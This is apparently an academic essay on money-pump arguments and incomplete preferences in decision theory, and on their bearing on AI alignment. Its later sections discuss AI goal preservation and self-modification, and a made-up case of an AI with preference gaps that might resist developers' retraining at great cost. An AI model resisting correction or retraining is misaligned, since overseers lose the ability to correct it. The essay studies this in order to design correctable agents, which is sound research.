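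Foresight helps the candidate only if the offers come in a favorable order. Suppose the dean first offers to end the meeting and let her keep the full professorship for $20. If she declines, he offers the associate post, and if she declines that, the assistant post. If she refuses everything, she keeps the full professorship for free. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would take the assistant post at the last offer, so at the offer before it she would take the associate post, which she prefers to the assistant one. Her first choice is therefore between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate post, and she pays. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, defend pumps against cyclic preferences in which backward reasoning leads the agent to end the sequence at her first choice, so the argument needs no assumption about how she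 would behave after an irrational choice.

The career chooser can lose only under certain choice rules, such as maximality applied to one swap at a time. If she follows that rule and tosses a fair coin whenever she lacks a preference, she ends up with Y in a quarter of cases, and over ten separate runs she has a 94% chance of losing at least once. A trader who is equally happy with X and Y+ never loses by offering her these swaps and sometimes gains.

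Planning ahead is not enough to prevent the loss. Before the first offer, she can rule out Y because she prefers Y+, and decide to swap once and stop at X. But if she reconsiders at the second offer and looks only at what is still available, she may take Y after all, because Y+ is gone and she does not prefer X to Y. The loss occurs because her choice rule does not account for what she gave up. The post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes this objection to Gustafsson's treatment of cyclic preferences. The objection is stronger here, because the career chooser could use her memory without going against any preference.

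### Refusing trades that any utility function ranks lower

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) proposes a rule that needs neither memory nor foresight. It models an agent as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function, and any subagent can veto a trade that would lower its own utility. On the two-offer tree, the career chooser refuses to swap Y+ for X because her score on the second scale would fall from 6 to 1.

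Under the rule, each trade she accepts leaves both scores at least as high as before. No sequence of trades can therefore leave her with something she prefers less than what she started with, even if the trader knows all her preferences in advance.

But the rule also makes her miss gains. Suppose the offers are reversed, so that she starts with Y, can swap it for X for free, and can then swap X for Y+ for free. Making both swaps would take her from (1,5) to (2,6), an improvement on both scales. The veto rule blocks the first swap because her second scale would fall from 5 to 1, so she keeps Y. Her strategy is dominated because making both swaps would have been better, even though she ends up no worse off than she started.

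The rule, a veto over changes to the status quo, also gives no guidance when she holds nothing, because there is then no status quo. Suppose she must pick one of two doors, with Y+ and X behind the first, and X+ and Y behind the second, where X+ is the slightly better clarinet career at (6,2). If she opens the first door, she might pick X, although X+ was behind the second. If she opens the second, she might pick Y, although Y+ was behind the first. Gustafsson calls this the Dual-Souring Money Pump.

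### Gustafsson's pump for completeness

Gustafsson does not think the two-offer tree is a plausible way to exploit anyone, since the trader may merely exchange one career for another. He uses it to argue that a rational agent would refuse the first swap, then constructs a longer tree in which this caution leaves agents worse off. His argument for refusing the first swap has five steps.

1. Making both swaps is irrational, because she ends up with Y when she could have kept Y+.
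2. If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then some choice in the sequence is irrational.
3. The second swap is not irrational. When she makes it, only X and Y are available, and she does not prefer X to Y. Gustafsson relies here on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that only the options still open to an agent should guide its choice.
4. So if she makes both swaps, the first one is irrational.
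5. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent in fact does later. So the first swap is irrational even if she would go on to refuse the second.

Gustafsson once held that the first swap was fine for someone who then stopped. He gave up this view because it violates the principle in step 5. He concedes that the conclusion may seem puzzling if the person is certain that she would stop.

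Wlodek Rabinowicz has challenged step 2. A utility function that puts weight 0.7 on the career chooser's first scale ranks X above Y+, and one with weight 0.4 ranks Y above X, so each swap is an improvement according to some function in her set. Yet every function in the set ranks Y+ above Y, so the pair of swaps is irrational although neither swap is irrational on its own. Gustafsson replies that the example has her treat each swap as if it were her last. He adds that even in a repaired version, if no single choice is irrational, the irrationality of the whole sequence could never keep her from completing it.

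Let Y⁻ be a legal career that pays less than Y and scores (0,4). She holds Y+ and knows that she will get up to four offers. Accepting any of them ends the trading.

1. She may swap Y+ for Y.
2. If she refused, she may swap Y+ for Y⁻.
3. If she refused again, she may swap Y+ for X+.
4. If she refused a third time, she may swap Y+ for X. If she refuses this too, she keeps Y+.

An agent who follows Gustafsson's cautious principle reasons backward from the last offer. At the fourth offer, she has no preference between Y+ and X, so she might choose either. At the third, refusing might leave her with X, which is worse than X+, and cannot lead to anything she prefers to X+, so the principle requires her to take X+. At the second, she is in effect choosing between Y⁻ and X+, and she might choose either. At the first, refusing might leave her with Y⁻, which is worse than Y, and cannot lead to anything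 she prefers to Y, so she takes Y. She has given up the better-paid legal career (Y+) for a worse-paid version of it (Y), though she could have kept Y+ by refusing all four offers.

Gustafsson calls this the Precaution Money Pump. Unlike the two-offer tree, it is forcing, because the cautious agent must accept the first offer. He adds that if the gaps persist despite small differences in money, a trader could extend the scheme backwards. The agent would then first choose between paying a large sum to make the trader go away and facing a long series of further rounds with gradually smaller payments.

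Besides the five steps above, the argument assumes that the agent uses backward induction, at least at points it can reach without choosing irrationally. It also assumes that gaps are symmetrical, so that if a gap survives a slight worsening of one option, it also survives some worsening of the other. A third assumption is that a rational agent never pays for what it could have kept for free, and a fourth is that preferences are irrational if they would lead an otherwise rational agent to do so in some possible situation. Finally, the argument assumes that someone could face the four offers. Most of these assumptions are hard to object to in the career example, which has gaps of the required kind.

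The argument depends most heavily on Decision-Tree Separability, since without it the derivation of the cautious principle fails at step 3. Suppose the career chooser refuses X at the fourth offer because she has just turned down X+. Then refusing the third offer leads safely to Y+, so she may take X+ or hold out for Y+. Either way, she turns down Y at the start, because she prefers Y+ and can get it. The caution that made her give something up guarded against her own later choices, and she needs it only if those choices ignore what she has already refused.

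### The case against resolute choice

Someone who swaps Y+ for X and then refuses Y because she gave up Y+ is making a mild kind of resolute choice. Resolute choosers make a plan and stick to it, even when a later choice, considered alone, would permit them to depart from it. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed the idea, and David Gauthier and Lara Buchak also appeal to it.

Gustafsson objects that once she holds X, the better-paid legal career is a sunk cost. She can't get it back, so he sees no reason why its former availability should count against Y now. The economist Mark Machina argued that the past can matter to a present choice, because what someone has been through can change how much she values her current options. Gustafsson thinks this shows only that earlier choices can affect an option's value, not that the value depends on options she could have taken and didn't. He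 also thinks that if she ends up with Y, she should regret the first swap, because that was when she gave up something she prefers to Y. In the second swap she gave up only X, which she does not prefer to Y.

Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser. But he argues that rationality does not require resoluteness, because rationality applies to actions one at a time.

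The sunk-cost objection is strong when someone would let the past override a present preference. A person who sits through a film she hates because she paid for the ticket gives up an evening she would rather spend elsewhere. But at the second offer, the career chooser has no preference between X and Y to override. By Gustafsson's account, it would not be irrational for her to keep X. Separability implies that taking Y would not be irrational either, but it doesn't require her ever to take it. She can keep X every time, whether or not she thinks she has to, and she will never lose to this trader. *Choices without preferences* (2025), in *Psychological Review*, offers a rational analysis of choice with incomplete preferences and applies it to the sunk cost effect and to people's tendency to keep what they have.

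Resoluteness has greater drawbacks for some agents with complete preferences. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson 2026) considers people who are ambiguity-averse, meaning that they dislike unknown chances. Suppose someone draws one ball from an urn that is half red and half black and another from an urn whose mixture is unknown. An ambiguity-averse person would rather bet on red from the known urn than on red from the unknown one, and likewise for black.

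Before the bets pay out, she will learn whether the two balls match. If they match, the two red bets pay in the same cases, and so do the two black bets, so she is indifferent within each pair. If they don't match, a bet on red from the unknown urn pays in the same cases as a bet on black from the known urn. Because she can compare any two bets, she will then find black from the known urn at least as good as red from it, or the reverse. In the first case, she finds red from the unknown urn at least as good as red from the known urn whatever she learns, so she loses her original preference between the red bets. In the second case, she loses her original preference between the black bets for the same reason.

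A small penalty attached to the bet she first preferred then makes her want to switch, whichever news she gets. She foresees this and pays another small amount to commit to her bet before she learns anything. She could avoid this payment by refusing to switch later, but she would then be keeping a bet while preferring another available one. The career chooser who keeps X does not have to act against a preference in this way. So complete preferences do not guarantee safety from money pumps, and an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid Gustafsson's pumps with a weaker form of resoluteness than the ambiguity-averse person needs.

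### Agents that choose at random

Gustafsson has since published another argument, *A behavioural money-pump argument for completeness*, in *Theory and Decision* (2025). Elga and Gustafsson cite both this paper and his book for the claim that incomplete preferences make an agent vulnerable to money pumps, and they note that agents with complete preferences are immune to the set-ups in both works. The book defines a preference as a disposition to mentally rank two options when comparing them, whereas Thornley defines it by behaviour and treats random choice as the sign that a preference is missing. A behavioural argument for completeness could therefore apply directly to the agents Thornley wants to train.

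Whether an agent that chooses stochastically can be money-pumped depends on when it randomizes. An agent that tosses a coin at every offer will sometimes lose, as the 94% figure shows, whatever its hidden attitudes. But an agent can instead toss one coin at the start to decide whether to keep Y+ or to swap once and keep X, and then stick to that plan. It still ends up with each career half the time, and it never ends up with Y.

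This solution complicates the behavioural definition of a gap. The agent that tosses one coin always refuses Y when it holds X after giving up Y+. Thornley's definition, taken literally, counts this as a preference for X over Y, but the same agent would choose between X and Y at random if offered them with no history. The definition therefore has to cover only choices in which the agent has not already turned down something relevant, or allow the agent's preferences to change with its history. Under the first amendment, the agent has a gap between X and Y throughout. Under the second, it loses the gap after the first swap, even though it would still choose at random between the same careers in a fresh decision. The first description seems better, but the agent's choices are the same either way, and the trader gains nothing.

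### Thornley's rule and Petersen's theorem

Under Thornley's rule, an agent never chooses an option less preferred than one it has already turned down. In the two-offer tree, this keeps the career chooser from taking Y once she has given up Y+, so she ends up with Y+ or X. Behind the first of the two doors, she may not take X because she has passed up X+, so she takes Y+.

The rule never conflicts with an agent's preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she foresees her later choices, and she uses backward induction. Suppose she has turned down an option R and now has to choose between P and Q. The rule excludes P if she prefers R to P, which is a problem only if she also prefers P to Q. But then, by transitivity, she prefers R to both options, so if she had foreseen this choice and reasoned backwards from it, she would not have turned R down.

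However, the rule takes into account only the options she has already passed up, and some losses come from ignoring future options. In the reversed tree, she starts with Y, may swap it for X, and may then swap X for Y+. Keeping Y at the start does not break the rule, because she does not prefer X to Y, but she misses Y+. Backward induction does not rule out keeping Y, because she may expect to keep X at the second offer, and she has no preference between X and Y.

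Petersen (2023) solves this problem in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He distinguishes two kinds of safety. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never require it to accept a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences permit doing so. An agent with both properties is invulnerable. The veto rule makes an agent unexploitable but not opportunistic.

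Petersen assumes that the agent's preferences are strongly acyclic, meaning that no chain of weak preferences with at least one strict link leads back to where it started. This condition is weaker than transitivity. His choice rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, has two parts.

- The agent considers the plans still available to it and eliminates any that it disprefers to another. If it is indifferent between a remaining plan and an eliminated one, it eliminates the remaining plan too, and continues until nothing more drops out.
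- Among the plans that are left, it may follow any that was not strictly dominated by another plan earlier on.

The second part is a tie-breaker, so the agent never has to choose an option when it prefers another that is still available. At the second offer in the two-offer tree, the first part permits both X and Y. The second part rules out Y because, at the start, the plan leading to Y was worse than keeping Y+.

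He proves that, when the agent knows the tree, it finds a plan acceptable later if and only if it found that plan acceptable at the start. The agent can therefore reach exactly those final outcomes that survive the elimination at the beginning. In particular, it never ends up with an outcome when it could have had one it prefers.

Under certainty, the agent can always start on an acceptable plan, because a finite set of options without a preference cycle contains at least one that the agent does not disprefer to any other. As the agent moves through the decision tree, some alternatives disappear, but its original plan remains available and no better alternative appears, so it always has an acceptable continuation. The tie-breaker excludes any alternative that becomes attractive only because a better one has disappeared.

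Petersen proves a similar result under uncertainty for agents that keep re-evaluating their plans, provided that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent intends to do after it. This condition excludes puzzles in which someone predicts the agent's later choice and acts on the prediction. He removes the condition for agents that use a form of backward induction. When such an agent might later choose either of two options, it works out what it should do now in each case and then compares the solutions. Ordinary maximality, even in its strong form, is not enough for this method, and he shows that some agents without the tie-breaker would still miss out.

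The table lists the careers the agent can end up with under each rule. "One swap at a time" means Maximality without memory or foresight, and "caution" means the principle from Gustafsson's pump combined with backward induction.

| Rule | Start with Y+, offers of X then Y | Start with Y, offers of X then Y+ | Gustafsson's four offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One swap at a time | Y+, X or Y | Y, X or Y+ | Y+, X+ or X |
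| Veto rule | Y+ | Y | Y+ |
| Caution | Y+ | X or Y+ | Y |
| Thornley's rule | Y+ or X | Y, X or Y+ | Y+ or X+ |
| Petersen's rule | Y+ or X | X or Y+ | Y+ or X+ |

Ending up with Y is a loss in all three trees, and ending up with X is a loss in the last one, where X+ was available. Of the five rules, only Petersen's avoids every loss. It also leaves both careers open in every tree, so the agent's gap still affects what it does. David Lorell and Wentworth had argued that gaps make agents play strictly dominated strategies, but Petersen's theorem shows that this need not happen. There is a separate dispute about whether an agent would keep behaving this way over a long series of choices or gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete.

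### Irrational agents and agents that lose

Gustafsson's conclusion is about rationality, while the coherence argument in alignment is about what capable AI systems will be like. If he is right that the past should not matter to a rational agent, then a system using Thornley's or Petersen's rule is irrational in some respect, but it need not lose anything as a result. In the table, Petersen's rule never leads to a loss, and the one loss that Thornley's rule permits comes from failing to look ahead, not from taking the past into account.

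Alignment researchers who expect coherence argue that training, competition or the system's own reflection will remove tendencies that waste resources. These pressures would work against an agent that loses by swapping Y+ for X and then X for Y, but it could stop losing either by completing its preferences or by keeping track of what it has turned down. Gustafsson's argument doesn't imply that the pressures would favour completing its preferences. If anything, they would work against an agent that obeyed Separability and his cautious principle but kept its preferences incomplete, because it would pay the trader in the four-offer tree. Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that anyone who infers irrationality from exploitability has to answer many objections.

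A designer could build an agent that chooses in this way. A program can keep a list of the options it has turned down, check each new option against the list, and drop any entry that it disprefers to another. Planning ahead is harder, because a real agent rarely knows which offers are coming. But the agent in the two-offer tree can avoid the loss without planning ahead, because it only has to remember Y+ when it is offered Y. An agent that does not plan ahead can still miss gains, but so can an expected-utility maximizer that does not know which offers are coming.

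In practice, an AI system may not remember its earlier trades. A trader could make the first offer in one conversation and the second in another, and if nothing carries over between them, the system will treat X and Y as a fresh choice. A company running many copies of a system would face the same problem if one copy accepted the first swap and another the second. A system without shared memory could protect itself by always settling the same comparison in the same way, for example by ranking options according to a fixed weighted average of the two scales, but it would then choose as an expected-utility maximizer does. A system needs some record of its past, or a commitment that serves the same purpose, if it is to keep its preference gaps, choose at random between whole plans and avoid losses.

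An agent might also have the required memory and not use it. Petersen's theorem covers agents that follow his rule, but it does not imply that a trained system would follow it. Training could produce a system that considers each swap separately and sometimes loses, especially if no trader exploits this during training.

### Agents that violate transitivity

Thornley's defence assumes transitive preferences, while Petersen's assumes only that no preference cycle contains a strict preference. The difference matters because Gustafsson's argument for transitivity assumes completeness, so an agent that avoids exploitation by his money pump for completeness might also violate transitivity.

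Suppose the academic candidate prefers the full professorship to the associate post and the associate post to the assistant post, but has a preferential gap between the full professorship and the assistant post. If she considers one swap at a time, the dean can get her to exchange the full professorship for the assistant post, then charge her $20 to move up to the associate post and another $20 to return to the full professorship. She ends up with the job she started with and $40 less, even though she wanted to make both of the trades she paid for.

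Thornley's rule stops the loss, but once she has given up the full professorship, it bars her from taking the associate post, because she prefers the full professorship to it. So she has to stay with the assistant post, although she prefers the associate post and could have it. If her preferences were transitive, this could not have happened, because she would have preferred the full professorship to the assistant post and refused the first swap. Under Petersen's rule, she looks at all the outcomes at the start, finds that the full professorship is the only one to which she prefers no other, and keeps it. The dean therefore gains nothing, even though her preferences are neither complete nor transitive.

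The result changes if she is indifferent between the full professorship and the assistant post. Any worsening breaks an indifference, so she prefers the assistant post to the full professorship minus $20. If $20 is small enough, she still prefers the full professorship minus $20 to the associate post, which she prefers to the assistant post. She now has a cycle of strict preferences, which the dean can exploit. The same happens with any chain of weak preferences that returns to its start and contains a strict link, because small worsenings turn each indifference in the chain into a strict preference. This is why Petersen needs strong acyclicity, not just the absence of strict cycles.

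Memory and planning can't entirely remove the problem for an agent with a strict cycle. If it has to pick one of the three posts, it will prefer one of the others to the one it picks, so every plan is dominated. It can avoid paying the dean by resolving to keep its first contract, but then it has to refuse a swap that it prefers. This argument uses only the agent's strict preferences within the cycle, so it holds without completeness.

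The stronger conclusion, that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid exploitation, depends on completeness. Petersen's agents have preference gaps, so no single utility function represents their preferences, yet nobody can make them pay for what they could have kept. Less is settled about agents with gaps that also violate independence. The proof by Elga and Gustafsson and Gustafsson's pump for independence both assume complete preferences, so it is undecided whether a trader could exploit an agent that has gaps and is averse to ambiguity.

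## Whether an agent would preserve its preferences or complete them

An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid losses if it keeps track of the options it has turned down. A designer who wants the agent's preferences to be incomplete also needs them to stay that way. But developers might retrain the agent, the agent might modify itself, or its past refusals might lead it to act as though its preferences were complete. The standard view in alignment is that capable agents protect whatever preferences they have.

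### The argument for goal preservation

Omohundro, whose papers are also a source of the coherence argument, claimed in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will have a drive to preserve its goals. An agent wants its future self to work towards its present goal because that makes success more likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly lists goal preservation, along with survival and acquiring resources, among the aims that are useful for almost any final goal. Suppose a system cares only about proving theorems, and its developers plan to retrain it to write poetry. It would then prove fewer theorems, so the retraining is bad by its present standards, and it will prevent the change if it can do so with little effort.

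The argument is meant to work for any goal, but it assumes the agent has only one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that survival can serve one of an agent's goals without serving its final goals taken together. Similarly, a change might hurt one goal and help another, and whether the agent objects then depends on how it trades them off.

### A theorem about self-modification

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalized Omohundro's argument and looked for cases where it fails. In their model, the agent acts at each step and then receives an observation. A utility function gives every history a score between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later scores by a factor γ per step. Each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function it will use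 from the next step on. The agent can therefore rewrite itself completely at any time, and it knows what each rewrite does.

Whether it uses this power depends on how it evaluates the future. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. An "ignorant" agent uses its current function, but assumes that it will go on choosing as it does now, whatever it does to itself. A "realistic" agent also uses its current function, and correctly predicts how its modified self would act. Its value for taking action a after history h is

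Q(h, a) = E[u(h, a, e) + γ V(h, a, e; π′)],

where e is the next observation, u is the current utility function, π′ is the policy that a installs, and V is the value of letting π′ take over, still measured by u.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess program that earns a reward between 0 and 1. The program finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. To see what each agent would do, suppose that γ is 0.9 and that the program earns an average of 0.5 per move when it tries to win and 0.1 when it doesn't care about winning.

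| Agent | Judges the future by | Value of keeping its goal | Value of using the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The function it will have later | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its current function | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Its current function | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent uses the bug. The ignorant agent sees no difference between using it and not using it, so it might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent refuses, because a version of itself that is always satisfied would stop trying to win.

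The main theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also chooses optimally by the original utility function, at every point the agent actually reaches. The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent has chosen optimally so far and considers installing a policy that would choose badly after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so installing that policy has a strictly lower value than keeping the original one, and the agent won't do it. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal policy never modifies itself. The new result is that all optimal policies make only harmless modifications, such as rewriting code to run faster.

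The theorem does not constrain how a modified policy would act in situations the agent never reaches. The utility function cannot refer to the modifications themselves, so the agent has no attitude to being modified as such. The proof also covers only changes the agent makes to itself. Everitt and colleagues add that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct a badly specified utility function. This follows by the same calculation if the correction would lower expected utility more than resisting would. They also expect an agent meant to learn its values to prefer to stop learning, and an agent meant to explore its environment to rewrite itself to explore less.

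All of this uses a single utility function. An optimal policy is one with the highest value, and the proof assumes that the values of any two policies can be compared.

### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, raise an objection to the informal argument that does not depend on completeness. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing ends for good reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom want a conclusion that holds whatever an agent's ends are, so they can appeal only to means-rationality. But an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has. Before the change it has not yet failed, and afterwards it no longer has the goal.

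Southan defended *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* in the comments on a post that announced the paper under the same title. One of the examples there is Ronya, whose goal on Monday is to eat cake whenever someone presents it to her. On Monday night she drops the goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's cake. A commenter argued that on Monday Ronya can already foresee that she will fail once if she drops the goal and never if she keeps it. Southan replied that she doesn't fail in either case, because by Tuesday declining cake doesn't fail any goal she has.

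Another critic describes Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She doesn't press it. The critic thinks she makes her mistake then, while she still wants a blue wall and can see that she won't get one. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They answer that means-rationality does not forbid people to set themselves up to fail at a goal they will no longer have when the failure comes. The critic responds that irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means, whether or not the person still has the goal by then.

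The critic seems right about the kind of agent that alignment researchers model. Such an agent wants a blue wall in the sense that it ranks futures with a blue wall higher, so when Marian leaves the button alone, she picks a future that she ranks lower. A commenter distinguished agents that add up the value of all future states by the values they have today from agents that add up the value of each state by the values they will have then. Everitt's realistic agents do the first, and his hedonistic agents do the second. Southan denied that the paper was about hedonistic agents, since it doesn't predict that an agent will change its goals and claims only that doing so would not be means-irrational. He also accepted that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and that AI systems might keep their goals for other reasons.

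Predicting that an agent will preserve its goals requires assuming that it judges the future by its present preferences. This assumption does not follow from intelligence or means-end reasoning alone, although it is natural to build an agent that way to carry out long projects. The same assumption is needed whether or not the agent's preferences are complete.

### A change that developers impose

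The following example, which is not from the literature, assumes that an agent with gaps in its preferences judges the future by its present preferences. An AI system rates futures on two scales, progress on a vaccine and progress on a new crop, and ranks them as the career chooser ranks careers. If its developers leave it alone, it will divide its time between the projects and expects (3,3). They plan to retrain it to work only on the vaccine, after which it expects (5,0) on its present scales.

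An expected-utility maximizer that weights the scales equally gets 3 if it stays as it is and 2.5 if it lets the retraining happen, so it will resist and will give up as much as half a point on each scale to do so. A maximizer with weight w on the vaccine compares 3 with 5w, so if w is above 0.6, it would give something up to be retrained. It would leave the decision to its developers only if w were exactly 0.6, and even then any small improvement to either future would make it prefer that future.

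The agent with the gap has no preference between (3,3) and (5,0). Maximality permits it to do nothing and let the developers go ahead with the retraining, even if the retraining becomes a little better or worse for either project. Its preferences are transitive, independent and continuous, and it judges the future by them, but it does not have to protect them. The claim that a capable agent will resist any change to its goals therefore depends on the agent having complete preferences, or at least on a reason to think it can rank the futures in question.

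But the same agent may also resist. If resisting lowers each score by a tenth of a point, the choice is between accepting retraining, at (5,0), and resisting, at (2.9,2.9). The agent still has no preference, because resisting scores higher on the crop scale and lower on the other. Maximality would let it give up nearly all of both scores to stop the retraining, since (0.1,0.1) still beats (5,0) on the crop scale. A maximizer with equal weights would stop resisting once the outcome fell to (2.5,2.5). An agent with incomplete preferences may therefore accept correction that a maximizer would resist, but it may also give up much more than a maximizer would to prevent correction.

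The status quo rule, under which an agent gives up its current prospect only for one it prefers, does not help much. If the retraining will happen unless the agent intervenes, then (5,0) is arguably the status quo, and the agent will not swap it for (2.9,2.9). If the retraining needs the agent's cooperation, the status quo is (3,3), and the agent will refuse to cooperate. A designer who wants the agent to reliably accept retraining has to add a condition, such as neutrality, which forbids the agent from giving up anything to shift probability between different times of shutdown.

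An agent with incomplete preferences will still protect them against changes that are worse on every scale it cares about. If the developers' change would leave the system with (2,2), the system prefers (3,3), so maximality does not permit it to allow the change when it could prevent the change without giving anything up.

### Whether an agent would defend its gaps

A designer who relies on gaps worries most about changes that fill them. Thornley noticed that the usual argument for why agents preserve their preferences doesn't apply to gaps. An agent that prefers one future to another has a reason to keep that preference, because if someone reversed it, the agent would later choose the future it now disprefers. An agent with a gap between X and Y+ has no such reason to keep the gap, because if it came to prefer X, it would choose X, which it already regards as an acceptable choice.

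This holds for a whole set of preferences as well as for a single pair. Suppose the career chooser replaces her two scales with a weighted average in which both weights are positive. If she used to prefer one option to another, the preferred option also has the higher average, so her new self will never pick an option when her old self would have preferred an available alternative. If she used to toss a coin between X at (5,1) and Y+ at (2,6), her expected scores were (3.5,3.5). If she now always takes X, she gets (5,1), and her old self had no preference between the two prospects. The same reasoning indicates what remains of Everitt's theorem for an agent with incomplete preferences. The agent can avoid any self-modification that leads to a plan worse than one it had available, but in some of the plans it finds acceptable, it gives itself complete preferences.

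Thornley calls this a serious limitation. He mentions Tim L. Williamson's argument that agents with gaps will often prefer to keep them, because filling them leads to choices elsewhere that look bad from the agent's current point of view. Thornley was not convinced by the short version of the argument. The argument cannot apply to an agent that adopts fixed positive weights, but it could apply to a cruder change. For example, if the career chooser stopped caring about the second scale, she might take (5,0) when she could have had (5,1). Thornley also suggested training an agent to value its current pattern of preferences for its own sake, though he would not want to rely on this. Everitt's model excludes such agents because its utility functions cannot refer to modifications.

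### The contract argument

An agent that does not mind losing the gaps in its preferences might still keep them out of inertia. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) makes the stronger claim that an agent with gaps has a reason to fill them. Four years earlier, Wentworth had modelled such an agent as a committee in which each member can veto a trade. He changed his mind after Nate Soares pointed out that the members could make contracts with each other.

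In one example, John and David have to share a pizza. They assign the same utilities to the best and worst toppings but different utilities to the rest.

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John and David will get three chances to trade their current pizza for a randomly chosen one, and they trade only if both like the new one better. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. As a pair, they have no preference between anchovy and either of these, so John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. If each gave up his veto, they could trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni.

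That deal might be bad for David if it replaced anchovy with pepperoni too often. Wentworth and Lorell therefore randomize which vetoes are removed, choosing the probabilities so that the pair ends up with anchovy exactly as often as before. They leave the probabilities as symbols, but a simple case shows how this works. Suppose the pair starts with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any of the four other toppings. The table gives the chances, in 64ths, of ending up with each pizza.

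| Final pizza | Both keep their vetoes | Only John gives way | Both give way | John gives way, David does so with probability 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 14 | 13 | 19 | 17 |
| Anchovy | 9 | 13 | 7 | 9 |
| Sausage | 37 | 37 | 37 | 37 |

If both John and David give way, the chance of anchovy falls from 9 in 64 to 7 in 64. If only John gives way, it rises to 13 in 64. If David gives way two times out of three, the average is still 9 in 64, and the contract's only effect is to move a 3 in 64 chance from mushroom to pepperoni. This makes both of them better off, no matter how strongly David feels about anchovy. After the lottery, a single utility function describes how the pair trades. Two times in three, it ranks sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. Otherwise, the ranking is the same except that pepperoni and anchovy tie.

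Wentworth and Lorell generalize this to any finite set of states in which an agent prefers B to A and has no preference between C and either of them, as in the career example. Adding a preference for C over A makes C more frequent, and adding a preference for B over C makes it less frequent, so the agent can add each with a probability chosen to leave C's frequency unchanged and shift probability from A to B. If the preferences contain no such triple, the states fall into tiers, with no preferences inside a tier and a complete ranking between tiers, and numbering the tiers produces a utility function. They conclude that "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization", and that people who hope to use incomplete preferences for safety must find a way around the argument.

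Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as an intuitive sketch and list several weaknesses. One is that John and David ignore the future when they trade but think ahead when they sign the contract. They reply that this is realistic if a designer, evolution, or a training process sets a system's preferences in advance. Another is that if offers were to exchange one specific pizza for another, the pair might accept a worse pizza to trade it later, and the value of a pizza would then change with time and information. Finally, if John and David disagreed about which offers were likely, there might be no probabilities that suited them both.

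### Thornley's reply

Thornley objects that the argument considers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, the veto over single trades. An agent could instead compare whole sequences of trades. It would refuse any sequence when another available one did at least as well on all its utility functions and better on at least one, and choose arbitrarily among the rest. He calls this the Caprice Rule, and it adds foresight to his earlier advice about options an agent has turned down. If the pair follows the rule and knows that it can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, it will not stop at mushroom, so a contract would bring no further improvement.

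An agent that cannot foresee the later offer will not follow the better sequence. But Thornley points out that it also won't know it missed anything, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. He thinks the contract argument does show that someone who plans ahead for a system that doesn't can sometimes improve its results by completing its preferences. In the traditional coherence argument, by contrast, the system itself finds out that it should become a utility maximizer.

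Even a designer in that position doesn't always gain. Suppose a system choosing between the clarinet, X, and the law, Y, will be in one of two equally likely situations. In the first, taking X makes Y+ available later, so stopping at Y is a mistake. In the second, taking Y makes X+ available later, so stopping at X is a mistake. If the system takes X with probability p, it makes a mistake with probability 0.5(1 − p) + 0.5p, which is 0.5 whatever p is. Fixing a preference helps only if one situation is likelier. If the first has a 60% chance and the second 40%, always taking X reduces the risk to 40%, and only a system that looks ahead can do better.

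Wentworth answered that an agent can plan ahead and still not know what it will be offered, and that small decision trees are a poor model of the real world. Thornley responded by treating an uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose the career chooser holds Y, worth (1,5), and can swap it for X. If she swaps, she has a 50% chance of later being offered Y+, which she would accept. Swapping is then worth (3.5,3.5) on average. She has no preference between that and Y, so she may swap or not.

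One commenter thought that keeping Y was still a mistake, because swapping would leave her with either Y+, which she prefers to Y, or X, which she doesn't rank against Y, so she could only gain. Thornley showed that this principle gives her circular preferences. Let X⁻ and Y⁻ be slightly worse versions of the two careers. By the commenter's reasoning, she must prefer Y to an even gamble between Y⁻ and X+, that gamble to X, X to an even gamble between X⁻ and Y+, and that gamble to Y. The commenter had also constructed a money pump in which an agent pays to complete its preferences, but later decided that it did not work against an agent following the Caprice Rule.

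Thornley's reply succeeds against the claim that incomplete preferences imply a dominated strategy. It is weaker against the scenario that Wentworth and Lorell present as realistic, in which training shapes a system that decides one step at a time. Training might favour completed preferences in such a system because they score better, and Thornley accepts that training might make preferential gaps hard to maintain. Wentworth also noticed that in all of Thornley's examples the agent has no preference between its original preferences and the completed ones, so it never wants to stay incomplete. Thornley agreed that this was still a problem.

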